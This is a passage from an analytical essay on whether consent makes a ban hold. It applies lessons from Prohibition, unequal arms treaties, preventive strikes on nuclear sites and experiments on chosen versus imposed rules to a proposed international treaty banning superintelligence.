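In the late 1930s, after repeal, about two-fifths of Americans still told pollsters they supported national Prohibition, and some states kept their own bans, the last until 1966. A more flexible rule might have kept more of this support. The Wickersham Commission wanted any revised amendment to let Congress either regulate or prohibit alcohol, and Blocker thinks a version that allowed beer and light wine might have survived. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* similarly argues that partial bans can improve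 health with acceptable downsides and without much enforcement.

### Stills and chips

The comparison with AI is weakest on production. Anyone with sugar, yeast and a bucket can make alcohol, whereas nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, and depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Training a frontier model also takes a large building full of these chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would find training sites far more easily than Prohibition agents found stills.

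An AI ban would also take less away from ordinary people than Prohibition, which tried to stop tens of millions of them from doing something they already enjoyed. The MIRI draft would let people keep using permitted AI and would mainly deny them products that nobody has built yet. This should reduce resentment, but it doesn't remove the temptation for a government or company to break the ban. Bootleggers needed a steady flow of customers, and each sale risked exposing them. A secret superintelligence project would avoid that particular risk because it would need no customers.

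Other parts of Prohibition's history apply better to AI. An AI treaty would probably rely on each member to police its own companies, as the federal government relied on the states. Chips have many legitimate uses, as industrial alcohol did, and chipmakers would gain from loose rules. The Volstead Act, which set the alcohol limit after the states had ratified the amendment, is perhaps the clearest warning. The MIRI draft's computing limits could likewise change after governments had joined, so a country that had agreed to restrict a few giant data centres might later have to restrict its universities too.

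There would be good technical reasons for such a change. The Wickersham Commission observed that enforcement had not kept pace as alcohol became cheaper and simpler to produce, and the same could happen with AI. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run that needed 100,000 chips when a ban began would fit on 16 chips after about eight years, and the MIRI draft does not require owners to declare that many. At half the speed, it would take sixteen years.

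Control of the factories would still help at that point, because nobody can make such chips in a cellar and old ones wear out. The draft's restrictions on research might also slow the fall. But thousands of firms and laboratories would own enough hardware to break the rule, and inspectors would need those organisations' staff, suppliers and neighbours to report violations. A few governments and chipmakers could probably enforce the ban in its early years with little help from the public. Wider consent would become important later, after people had lived with the burdens of enforcement for a decade or more.

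## Case studies: unequal weapons treaties and one-time strikes

Governments can leave most treaties, unlike American states that disliked Prohibition, which could stop enforcing it but could not leave the country. Over the past century, governments have agreed to several arms treaties that gave some members more rights than others. A few of the disadvantaged members left or cheated, but many kept to the rules despite complaining for decades.

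Governments have also bombed other countries' nuclear sites rather than rely on an agreement. These attacks are probably the closest real equivalent to the pivotal acts that AI researchers debate, though they were much smaller and each targeted one country.

| Treaty | How members took on its duties | Could others see a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles disarmament clauses (1919) | The victors dictated them to Germany | Partly, until inspectors left in 1927 | Secret evasion, then open rejection in 1935 |
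| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Five powers negotiated unequal limits | Mostly, because battleships are hard to hide | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty expired in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | States joined one by one, with unequal duties | Partly, through inspections | Still in force, with one announced withdrawal and several cheats |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | States joined one by one, with equal duties | Hardly | Still in force, despite a huge secret Soviet programme |

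### Versailles

German delegates could comment on the Treaty of Versailles in writing but not negotiate it face to face, and they signed after the Allies threatened to resume the war. The treaty limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. It described these limits as a first step towards disarmament by every nation. The other nations didn't follow, which gave Germans of nearly every party a grievance.

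Allied inspectors oversaw the destruction of most of Germany's heavy weapons, but German officers evaded the rules while the inspectors were there. They disguised the banned general staff as an ordinary office and later trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. This preserved skills but did not produce a large army, and Germany was still weak when Hitler took power in 1933. In March 1935 he announced an air force and conscription. A year later he sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised.

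Resentment explains only part of this. Bulgaria had to accept a similar treaty, which limited its army to 20,000 men, and resented it too. It evaded some of the rules but otherwise waited until its neighbours agreed to release it from them in 1938. Germany was strong enough to free itself, and Hitler wanted a war of conquest that no fair limit on arms would have allowed. Weak verification explains the secret training but not the events of 1935, which Hitler announced himself.

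By then the victors were no longer willing to punish Germany. Three months after Hitler's announcement, Britain signed an agreement that let him build a navy 35% as large as its own. The British were short of money and afraid of another war, but many had also come to think that Germany's demand for equal treatment was reasonable. The imposed terms had lost legitimacy among the people who were supposed to enforce them, which may have done more damage than German resentment.

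### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. In return for Japan's lower limit, the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, thought this was a good deal because the United States could easily outbuild Japan without limits.

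His naval adviser, Katō Kanji, had wanted 70% of the American total and considered 60% a humiliation. Critics joked that the ratio sounded like "Rolls-Royce, Rolls-Royce, Ford". The objection was also military, because Japanese planners believed that 70% would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had just crossed the Pacific.

The treaty held for over a decade, but its Japanese supporters suffered for backing it. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted a second treaty that extended the limits to smaller warships, over the objections of the naval staff, and a nationalist shot him later that year. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, and the governments that followed wanted to act in China without foreign interference. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for every navy. The Americans and British refused, and that December Japan gave notice that it would withdraw from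 the treaty.

Poor verification played little part in this. Members cheated a bit by building cruisers above the weight limit, but nobody could secretly build a fleet of battleships, so a government that wanted one had to leave. Resentment is harder to separate from ambition. France disliked being ranked with Italy at least as much as Japan disliked its own share, yet France stayed until the treaty expired and signed a weaker successor. Unlike France, Japan also had a plan for expansion that the treaty obstructed.

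Leaving the treaty was probably a mistake even for Japan's own interests. In 1940 the US Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70%, which Japan could not match. Katō Tomosaburō had been right that the unequal limit protected the weaker side. A government may still reject an unequal treaty that serves its interests, especially if its opponents at home can call the treaty an insult.

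### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) explicitly divides its members into two classes. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons while they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

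Nearly every state has joined the treaty on these terms. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built weapons. India objected to the treaty's unequal terms, but it also bordered a nuclear-armed China. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

Members had a selfish reason to accept second-class status, because the treaty also stopped their neighbours from getting the bomb. *A Broken Bargain?*, by the British security think tank BASIC, describes this as one of the bargains behind the treaty, alongside the promise of disarmament. A country such as Sweden or Egypt might consider the treaty unfair and still prefer it to living in a nuclear-armed region. In Hume's terms, members can support the treaty out of an opinion of interest without sharing an opinion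 of right.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it for a fixed period or for good. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. In exchange, the nuclear powers promised to finish a ban on nuclear tests and to support a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Governments signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. By agreeing to a permanent treaty, the other members gave up their best chance to demand these things again at a later renewal. Finke's five-year AI pact would let members keep that kind of leverage.

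Some of the frustrated members wrote their own treaty, which bans nuclear weapons for everyone. In 2017, 122 states voted for it, and it took effect in 2021, though no nuclear-armed state has joined. Despite their resentment, its supporters stayed in the NPT.

North Korea is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have announced its withdrawal. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. It announced that it was leaving in 1993, suspended the decision, announced it again in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea complained of unfair treatment, but it mainly seems to have wanted a weapon that would protect its government from attack, and equal duties under the treaty would not have provided that protection.

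The NPT has about 190 members and has had one withdrawal in 56 years, which is an excellent record. Its members have spent a combined 9,000 years or so in the treaty, so any one of them has had roughly a 0.01% chance of leaving in a given year. But a ban on superintelligence might fail if a single capable member left. Across the whole treaty, one exit in 56 years implies about a 1.8% chance of an exit each year, and at that rate a treaty has only about a 40% chance of going 50 years without one. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one event, and most countries couldn't build superintelligence alone, so their leaving would be less of a threat to a ban.

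### The 2026 review conference

NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. In 2026 they met in New York for four weeks and failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that an earlier passage condemning attacks on its nuclear sites had been removed. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided on 22 May not to put the draft forward. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

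Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue caused each deadlock: the Middle East zone in 2015 and the Russian-occupied nuclear plant in Ukraine in 2022. On this reading, the failures resulted mostly from wars and rivalries, and only indirectly from the treaty's unequal terms.

But the inequality mattered more than the Iran dispute suggests. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that blaming Iran hides the draft's weaknesses. Negotiators had already removed a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, had expired in February. Campaigners quoted by IDN-InDepthNews complained that the draft read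 as though the nuclear-armed states had written it. When Viet asked only for an agreement on improving future reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

A failed conference doesn't change anyone's duties. Members also failed to agree on a final document in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the treaty survived. Because the conference works by consensus, one government can block a text that all the others support, so the outcome is a poor measure of whether most members think the treaty is legitimate. In the closing debate, several groups of states still called the treaty a "cornerstone" of international security, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* (2026). But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds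 that disagreements continued in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention treats its members almost equally, because all give up germ weapons completely. But it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

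The Soviet government helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its germ weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

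Unfair terms can't have caused this, since the Soviet Union had the same duties as the United States and more influence than almost anyone else. Distrust may have contributed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's civilian branch, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had really stopped. If that was typical, equal duties did little good because nobody could check whether others were fulfilling them. Levi's account of quasi-voluntary compliance would predict this weakness.

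### Who leaves and who hides

Germany, Japan and North Korea were all on the disadvantaged side of the treaties they openly rejected. The favoured members had the easier option of staying in and neglecting their own duties. All five recognised nuclear powers are now modernising their arsenals. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT after New York* notes that this may be legal, because the NPT sets no timetable for disarmament, but that many other members see it as a breach of the treaty's spirit. Those members then have less reason to accept restraint themselves.

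Whether a dissatisfied government left a treaty or cheated in secret seems to have depended mostly on how easily others could detect cheating. The Soviet Union could stay in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheat because a germ laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Japan could not hide a battle fleet, so it left openly. North Korea tried cheating first and moved towards leaving after inspectors noticed. Four treaties are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern fits the compliance inequality, in which a low chance of detection makes secret cheating more attractive than leaving.

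AI has features of both battleships and germ weapons. A giant data centre is hard to hide, like a battleship, so a government would probably have to defy the ban openly to train a forbidden model in one. Research on better algorithms is easier to hide, like germ research, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building. Resentful members of an AI treaty might therefore obey the limits on hardware but secretly ignore the limits on research, until their algorithms were good enough to train a forbidden model with only a small amount of hardware.

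### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-designed research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Iraq was a member of the NPT and had agreed to inspections of the reactor. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and the IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel, as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* recounts.

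In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used Iraqi sources that became available after the American invasion of 2003 to study the effects of the raid on Osirak. She found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, but within a decade Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon. These findings challenged the view, which many people had held for years, that the raid proved a small use of force could stop a nuclear programme.

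Saddam Hussein already wanted nuclear weapons before the attack. Bennett Ramberg, a former American official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that Saddam had been telling aides since 1978 that Iraq needed them. But the effort was disorganised, and Osirak was badly suited to it because Iraq would have had to make plutonium there while French staff and international inspectors watched. After the bombing, Saddam no longer had to work with the French and turned to enriching uranium in secret.

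Defenders of the strike think it gained valuable time. The Israeli analyst Ephraim Kam, quoted by Israel National News, believes that without the strike Iraq would probably have had a nuclear weapon before it invaded Kuwait in 1990, which might have deterred the United States from driving it out. His argument depends on Osirak having been more useful for making bombs than Braut-Hegghammer and Ramberg think it was. Saddam's later behaviour gives the argument some support, though. Shortly before the 1991 war, Iraq tried to make a weapon from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. The attempt failed, but it suggests that inspections at Osirak would not have restrained him for ever.

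Both sides may be partly right. The strike removed one possible route to a bomb and made Iraq pursue another with more determination, in places that nobody was inspecting. There is no way to test which effect was larger. Iraq's defeat in 1991 ended the programme, but American bombing missed much of the hidden equipment, and inspectors had to find and destroy the rest.

These inspections were as one-sided as those under the Treaty of Versailles, and they worked, but they did not produce lasting trust. The inspectors left in 1998, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that no longer existed.

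### The attacks on Iran

Iran's programme was far more advanced than Iraq's when Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons normally use. If enriched further, the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. The IAEA had said it saw no sign of a systematic weapons programme.

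President Trump declared Iran's nuclear programme "obliterated". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought the strikes had delayed Iran's ability to make a weapon "considerably", but said a country with enough knowledge can rebuild. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later visited some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones.

The strikes ended close observation of the programme. Inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost every day before then. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of the highly enriched uranium. More than eight tonnes of less enriched uranium also remained unverified. Iran had recently let inspectors into the Bushehr power plant but not into its other declared facilities.

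One Iranian enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

The 2025 strikes did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme for the attackers either. The United States and Israel began a second war on 28 February 2026, less than nine months after the first, and hit nuclear sites again. The heaviest fighting died down in April, but negotiations over the programme had not begun by November. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

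Iranian politicians now object to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) itself. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports that the lawmakers complained of "structural discrimination" and claimed that accepting inspections had only helped enemies choose targets. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the IAEA can't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Parliament put withdrawal on its agenda in October, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*, but Iran was still a member then. In mid-November, a senior lawmaker was still calling withdrawal a serious national demand (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)).

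These statements come from a government with an obvious interest in blaming its attackers. Iran had built secret enrichment sites long before 2025, and inspections had not stopped it from accumulating the uranium. Supporters of the strikes can also point out that Iran is not known to have built a bomb since. But nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how close it is to building one, largely because of the bombing.

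### How often force must be repeated

Few people who study these attacks expect the effects to be permanent. Peter Ford, in a study of the Osirak raid, concludes that preventive strikes can at best buy time for other policies. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from October 2011, Braut-Hegghammer suggests the result depends on how much the target already knows. A country at an early stage may decide rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and has a new reason to want a deterrent.

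Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 is the best example of a strike with a lasting effect. Ramberg attributes its success to Syria's inability to rebuild the reactor, since North Korea had done the engineering. The civil war that began in 2011 presumably made rebuilding even harder.

The interval between strikes strongly affects the chance of long-term success. Suppose attackers want to keep a country from finishing a weapon for 30 years, and each strike has a 95% chance of working. If each strike delays the weapon by ten years, they need three, and the chance that all three work is about 86%. If the target rebuilds in two years, they need fifteen, and the chance falls to 46%. Resentment can shorten the interval by making the target more determined, while a settlement that the target accepts can lengthen it or make the next strike unnecessary.

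Attackers may also strike again without needing to, because they can't see what the target is doing. The short gap between the two wars with Iran therefore doesn't measure how quickly Iran was rebuilding. The clearest example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which happened after Iraq's weapons programme had already ended.

An AI ban backed by force would face similar problems. A country that buys all its advanced chips abroad would be in Syria's position, and one successful strike might stop it for years if suppliers refused to replace the hardware. The United States and China would be more like Iran, but with far more knowledge and the means to hit back. Governments would also remember what Iranian lawmakers said about inspections. The MIRI draft follows arms-control precedents and asks members to declare their large chip clusters, but a member that feared an attack might see that declaration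 as a list of targets.

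## Experiments on chosen and imposed rules

Historians can rarely isolate the effect of consent. Resentment of the dictated terms, for instance, was only one reason Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles. In an experiment, researchers can put two groups under the same rule and let only one group choose it. Several teams have done this, mostly with games played for small sums of money, and people usually follow the rule better when they have chosen it.

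### A fine that players voted for

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports probably the most careful of these experiments, run with 276 students at Brown University. In each round, two students chose between cooperating and acting selfishly. If both cooperated, each got 50 points, worth a dollar, and if both were selfish, each got 40. If only one cooperated, the selfish player got 60 and the cooperator got 10. A selfish choice paid more whatever the other player did, and by the tenth round only 7% of students cooperated.

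Each group of four then voted on a 12-point fine for anyone who acted selfishly towards a cooperator, though the instructions never used the word "fine". The computer randomly chose whether to count the votes and, if not, whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether the fine applied in their group and whether their votes had decided this.

In the next round, 72% of students cooperated in groups that had chosen the fine, compared with 50% in groups where the computer had imposed it. This comparison is misleading because groups that chose the fine had more students who wanted it, and those students may have been more cooperative anyway. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared students who had voted the same way.

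| | Cooperated when the group chose the fine | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Voted against it | 41% | 42% |

The students in the top row all wanted the fine and got it. They differed only in whether the computer had counted their group's votes, which was random.

Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that chose the fine than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 4 of those points to the kind of people in each group, 36 to the fine itself, and 14 to the group having chosen it. By this estimate, the fine raised cooperation about 40% more when the group had chosen it.

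People who win a vote also learn that others want to cooperate, and this might explain the effect. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this in more sessions with 148 other students. Some learned that at least two people in their group had voted for the fine, although the computer had ignored the votes and imposed it. Among supporters of the fine who knew this, 62.5% cooperated, well below the 82% among supporters whose groups had chosen the fine by vote. Knowing how others voted seems to explain only about a fifth of the effect.

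The result has some weaknesses. The vote did not at first make people on the losing side more cooperative, though they cooperated more in later rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperators. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared whole groups that had split two against two, the advantage of a chosen fine was only about 8 points and usually not statistically significant. Among supporters of the fine with above-average maths scores, the effect almost vanished (77% against 76%). That comparison involves few people, and another test of strategic skill showed no such pattern. If the pattern is real, governments that employ professional strategists may care less than students do about who chose the rule.

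*The Democracy Effect* used a new statistical method on the same data and confirmed the result. It found no such effect in a different experiment, where people did a task for pay that didn't depend on anyone else's effort. Perhaps voting matters mainly when people have to rely on each other. Governments under an AI ban would be in that position, because each is safer if the others comply. An inspector counting chips for a fixed salary is more like the people doing the task, so a vote may not make her count more carefully.

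The effect may also depend on where people live. Björn Vollan and colleagues made a similar comparison in China in *Cooperation and authoritarian values* (2017). They did not find the American study's advantage for voted rules, and they linked this to how far participants accepted authoritarian norms. This matters for any agreement that depends on China as much as the United States.

### When the penalty is too small

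In *Why People Obey the Law* (2002), Tyran and Feld tested whether a group's approval can make up for a weak penalty. Players in groups of three each received 20 points, to keep or put into a common fund. Each point in the fund returned half a point to every member, so a player who contributed all 20 points got back 10 from that contribution. The law required players to contribute all their points. The fine for contributing less was 4 points under the mild law and 14 under the severe one.

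In the compliance inequality, g ≤ pF + v, the gain from cheating g was 10, and p was 1 because detection was certain. The severe fine was enough by itself to satisfy the inequality. Under the mild fine, a player would comply only if they felt an obligation v worth at least 6 points.

The severe law stopped nearly all cheating. The mild law made no significant difference when the experimenters imposed it, but when players had accepted it in a referendum, they provided the common good about three times as efficiently as with no law. Tyran and Feld (2006) report the same pattern in the published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*. Consent therefore mattered most where punishment was weak, and Finke expects punishment to be weak in an AI pact between great powers.

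Tyran and Feld think the vote worked by changing expectations. A player who sees others vote for the law expects them to obey it, and people who expect others to obey tend to obey too, much as in Levi's quasi-voluntary compliance. This explanation doesn't fit easily with the later Brown experiment, where knowing about other people's votes made little difference. But the students there may have doubted that an imposed fine would influence their partners, even partners who had voted for it. Dal Bó and colleagues themselves suggest that choosing a rule might strengthen a norm of cooperation or help people coordinate.

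A referendum is also only useful if people vote for the rule. In the Brown experiment, 47% of students voted against a fine that could have made them all richer. Dal Bó presents evidence, in a review of such experiments, that support for efficient rules may depend on how well people understand their situation. Voters would find the danger from superintelligence much harder to understand than a table with four payoffs.

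### Who does the punishing

People also seem to care how the enforcer got the job. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) had 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 cooperatives play a game much like Tyran and Feld's. In some groups a lottery picked one player as a monitor with the power to punish, while other groups elected their monitor after some practice rounds. Elected and random monitors punished in much the same way, but farmers contributed more under the elected ones.

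These farmers belonged to real cooperatives with their own free riders, who could, for example, sell their crops privately instead of through the cooperative. Grossman and Baldassarri found in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* that farmers who deferred more to the monitor in the game also cooperated more in their cooperatives. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that behaviour in the game reflected behaviour outside it.

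In *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (2015), Eric Dickson, Sanford Gordon and Gregory Huber measured legitimacy by what bystanders did. After players had contributed to a common fund, an authority could penalise one of them, and the rest could then help or hinder it. When players could see clearly what the authority was doing, they gave more help to one on a fixed salary than to one that kept the penalties it collected. The experimenters had controlled for the players' own financial interests, so those did not explain the difference. Secrecy reduced support for the salaried authority but not for the one that kept the penalties, which had less support to begin with.

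An AI agency run by the two leading AI powers might look like the authority that keeps the fines, since every limit on a third country protects their lead. Making its decisions public might not help much unless the agency also gave up that advantage.

Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players hand their power to punish to someone else. Cooperation lasted in groups that could do this, but not in groups where everyone punished separately. Cooperative people who disliked punishing gave their power to others who were willing to use it. Because the experiment compared these transfers of power with separate punishment, it can't show whether an enforcer nobody had chosen would have done as well.

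*Punishment*, a 2019 review, cites several experiments in which punishment promotes cooperation better when people decide on it by consensus. This finding applies poorly to the MIRI draft's council of two, where each member has a veto.

### Leaving something for the next group

In all these games, the people who kept the rule also enjoyed the benefits. But a ban that lasts for generations requires some people to make sacrifices for others who can never repay them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game to study this situation in *Cooperating with the future* (2014).

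Five people, called a generation, shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If together they took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next five people. If they took more, it stayed empty and all later generations got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another. Nobody could gain anything by leaving units behind. The players were Americans recruited online, who were paid $0.50 for taking part and up to $1 more from the game.

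Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools under each of several rules. Under the first, each of the five players took what they wanted. Under the second, everyone proposed an amount and all five received the median, or middle, proposal. Under the third, three players were bound by the median of their own proposals, and the other two took what they liked without knowing the result.

| Rule | Pools that survived the first generation | Share of all generations that left a full pool |
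|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 4 of 20 | 6% |
| Vote binding three of five | 14 of 20 | 32% |
| Vote binding everyone | 20 of 20 | 100% |

When players chose individually, no full pool reached a fourth generation. Although 68% of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, the minority who took more were enough to empty the pools. When a vote bound everyone, no generation exhausted a pool. When Hauser and colleagues made restraint harder, by lowering the chance of a next generation or the amount that a group could safely take, fully binding votes still preserved the pool in 71% to 94% of generations.

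Voting helped partly because three moderate players could overrule two greedy ones. It also led more players to be moderate. Under the binding vote, 88% proposed 10 units or fewer, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would take advantage of them.

Rough arithmetic shows how much this second change matters. If 68% of people are moderate, a random group of five has about a 15% chance of being all moderate but about an 81% chance of having a moderate majority. A binding vote would therefore save most pools even if it changed nobody's mind. But a pool with an 81% chance of surviving each generation has only a 4% chance of lasting 15 generations. If 88% of people are moderate, the chance of a moderate majority rises to nearly 99%, and the chance of lasting 15 generations rises to about 80%. When Hauser and colleagues simulated 15 generations by reshuffling their players' real decisions,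 84% of pools survived under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting.

It isn't clear that the vote made anybody more generous. A post about the experiment on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, leaves open whether voting made people feel more responsible for the future or just gave confidence to those who already did. Players may also have made moderate proposals because they could feel generous, usually without losing any money. A moderate proposal costs its author money only if it changes the median, which happens when the other four players are split two against two. If 88% of players are moderate, that happens about 7% of the time.

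For an AI ban, the most important feature of this experiment may be that the software enforced the vote perfectly. The greedy players couldn't exceed the limit, even though they never agreed to it. Hauser and colleagues did not test a limit of 10 units imposed without a vote, which would also have preserved every pool. So they showed that a majority will often choose restraint if it can bind everyone, but not that restraint has to be chosen to last. The partial voting results even give some support to the MIRI draft's plan to use force against outsiders, since two players outside the agreement could deplete the pool despite the other three's restraint.

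Each generation voted afresh, as Jefferson would have wanted, and kept choosing restraint. That is encouraging for anyone who would rather renew a ban periodically than make it permanent. But these voters gave up at most a few dimes for strangers, and the rule was easy to understand. Hauser and colleagues also excluded people who failed a test on the instructions, nearly half of those who took it.

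Later studies with similar games also found that individual choice protects the future badly. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found that groups seldom contributed enough for later generations when nobody could punish free riders. Letting members of the same generation punish each other helped only partly. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), some players had a 50% chance of inheriting the pool themselves. These players left more behind, except when the experimenters played recordings of people chatting, which may have made the group seem larger. Many supporters of an AI ban expect superintelligence within their own lifetimes, so they too would have a personal stake in restraint, at least at the start.

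### From games to governments

These experiments establish that choosing a rule can change how people behave under it, even when the rule and the people are the same. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a treaty.

The small stakes in these experiments are an obvious problem. Hauser and colleagues point to studies in which people playing online for small sums behaved much like people in laboratories playing for ten times as much. But even the larger sums were small, and a sense of obligation that outweighs a few dollars might not outweigh the prospect of superintelligence.

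The games also leave out most of the ways bans fail. Players couldn't hide a violation, bribe the monitor or leave. When the experimenters imposed a rule, it usually came from a computer or a lottery rather than from anyone who stood to gain from it. A government told by a richer rival to give up its chips would have someone to resent, so the experiments could understate the harm of imposing a rule as easily as they could overstate the benefit of choosing one.

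In the Brown experiment, the advantage of a chosen fine lasted through all ten remaining rounds, but the whole session took little more than half an hour. No group in any of these experiments had to live under a rule that an earlier group had voted for, as later generations under an AI ban would. The experiments therefore don't show whether people treat such a rule as their own or as somebody else's.

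Treaties also rely on officials who act for millions of people and can lose their jobs. Dal Bó and colleagues think their results may apply to villages, firms and university departments, but say it is unclear whether they apply to states. They cite some field studies below the level of the state, which found that farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and that Swiss cantons with more direct democracy have less tax evasion. But villages that write their own rules may be more cooperative to begin with.

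Benjamin Olken avoided that problem in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010). He had some of 49 Indonesian villages choose development projects by direct vote and the others choose at the usual meetings, which local elites tended to dominate. The projects turned out fairly similar, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with theirs and said they were more willing to contribute. The villages were choosing wells and roads, from which almost everyone stood to gain something.

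### Does fair treatment make people obey?

Few people vote on the rules they live under, but the psychologist Tom Tyler argues that fair treatment can have some of the same effect on whether they obey. He calls this procedural justice, which means that officials listen to people, apply the rules neutrally, explain their decisions and show respect. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported a survey of 1,575 Chicago residents, about half of whom he interviewed again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought they ought to obey the authorities reported fewer offences, even after he accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether police and courts had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the outcome they wanted.

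A survey like this can't easily separate cause from effect. Someone brought up to respect authority may, for that reason, both obey the law and remember the police as polite. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted that perceptions of fair treatment, legitimacy and obedience go together, but found little evidence that changing how police treat people makes them more likely to obey the law. Tyler replied that their conclusion was premature and that the research was already good enough to guide policy.

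Randomised trials have given mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues had police at some roadside breath tests follow a script based on procedural justice. Drivers stopped there thought better of the police than drivers at ordinary tests did. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar trial in Scotland, drivers' trust in the police fell.

David Weisburd and colleagues ran a larger trial, *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), at 120 crime hot spots in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of the 28 officers had a week of intensive training in procedural justice. Observers saw them treat people more respectfully than the untrained officers did. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime at their hot spots fell by 14% relative to the others. Residents of the trained officers' hot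 spots were less likely to think that police harassed people or used too much force.

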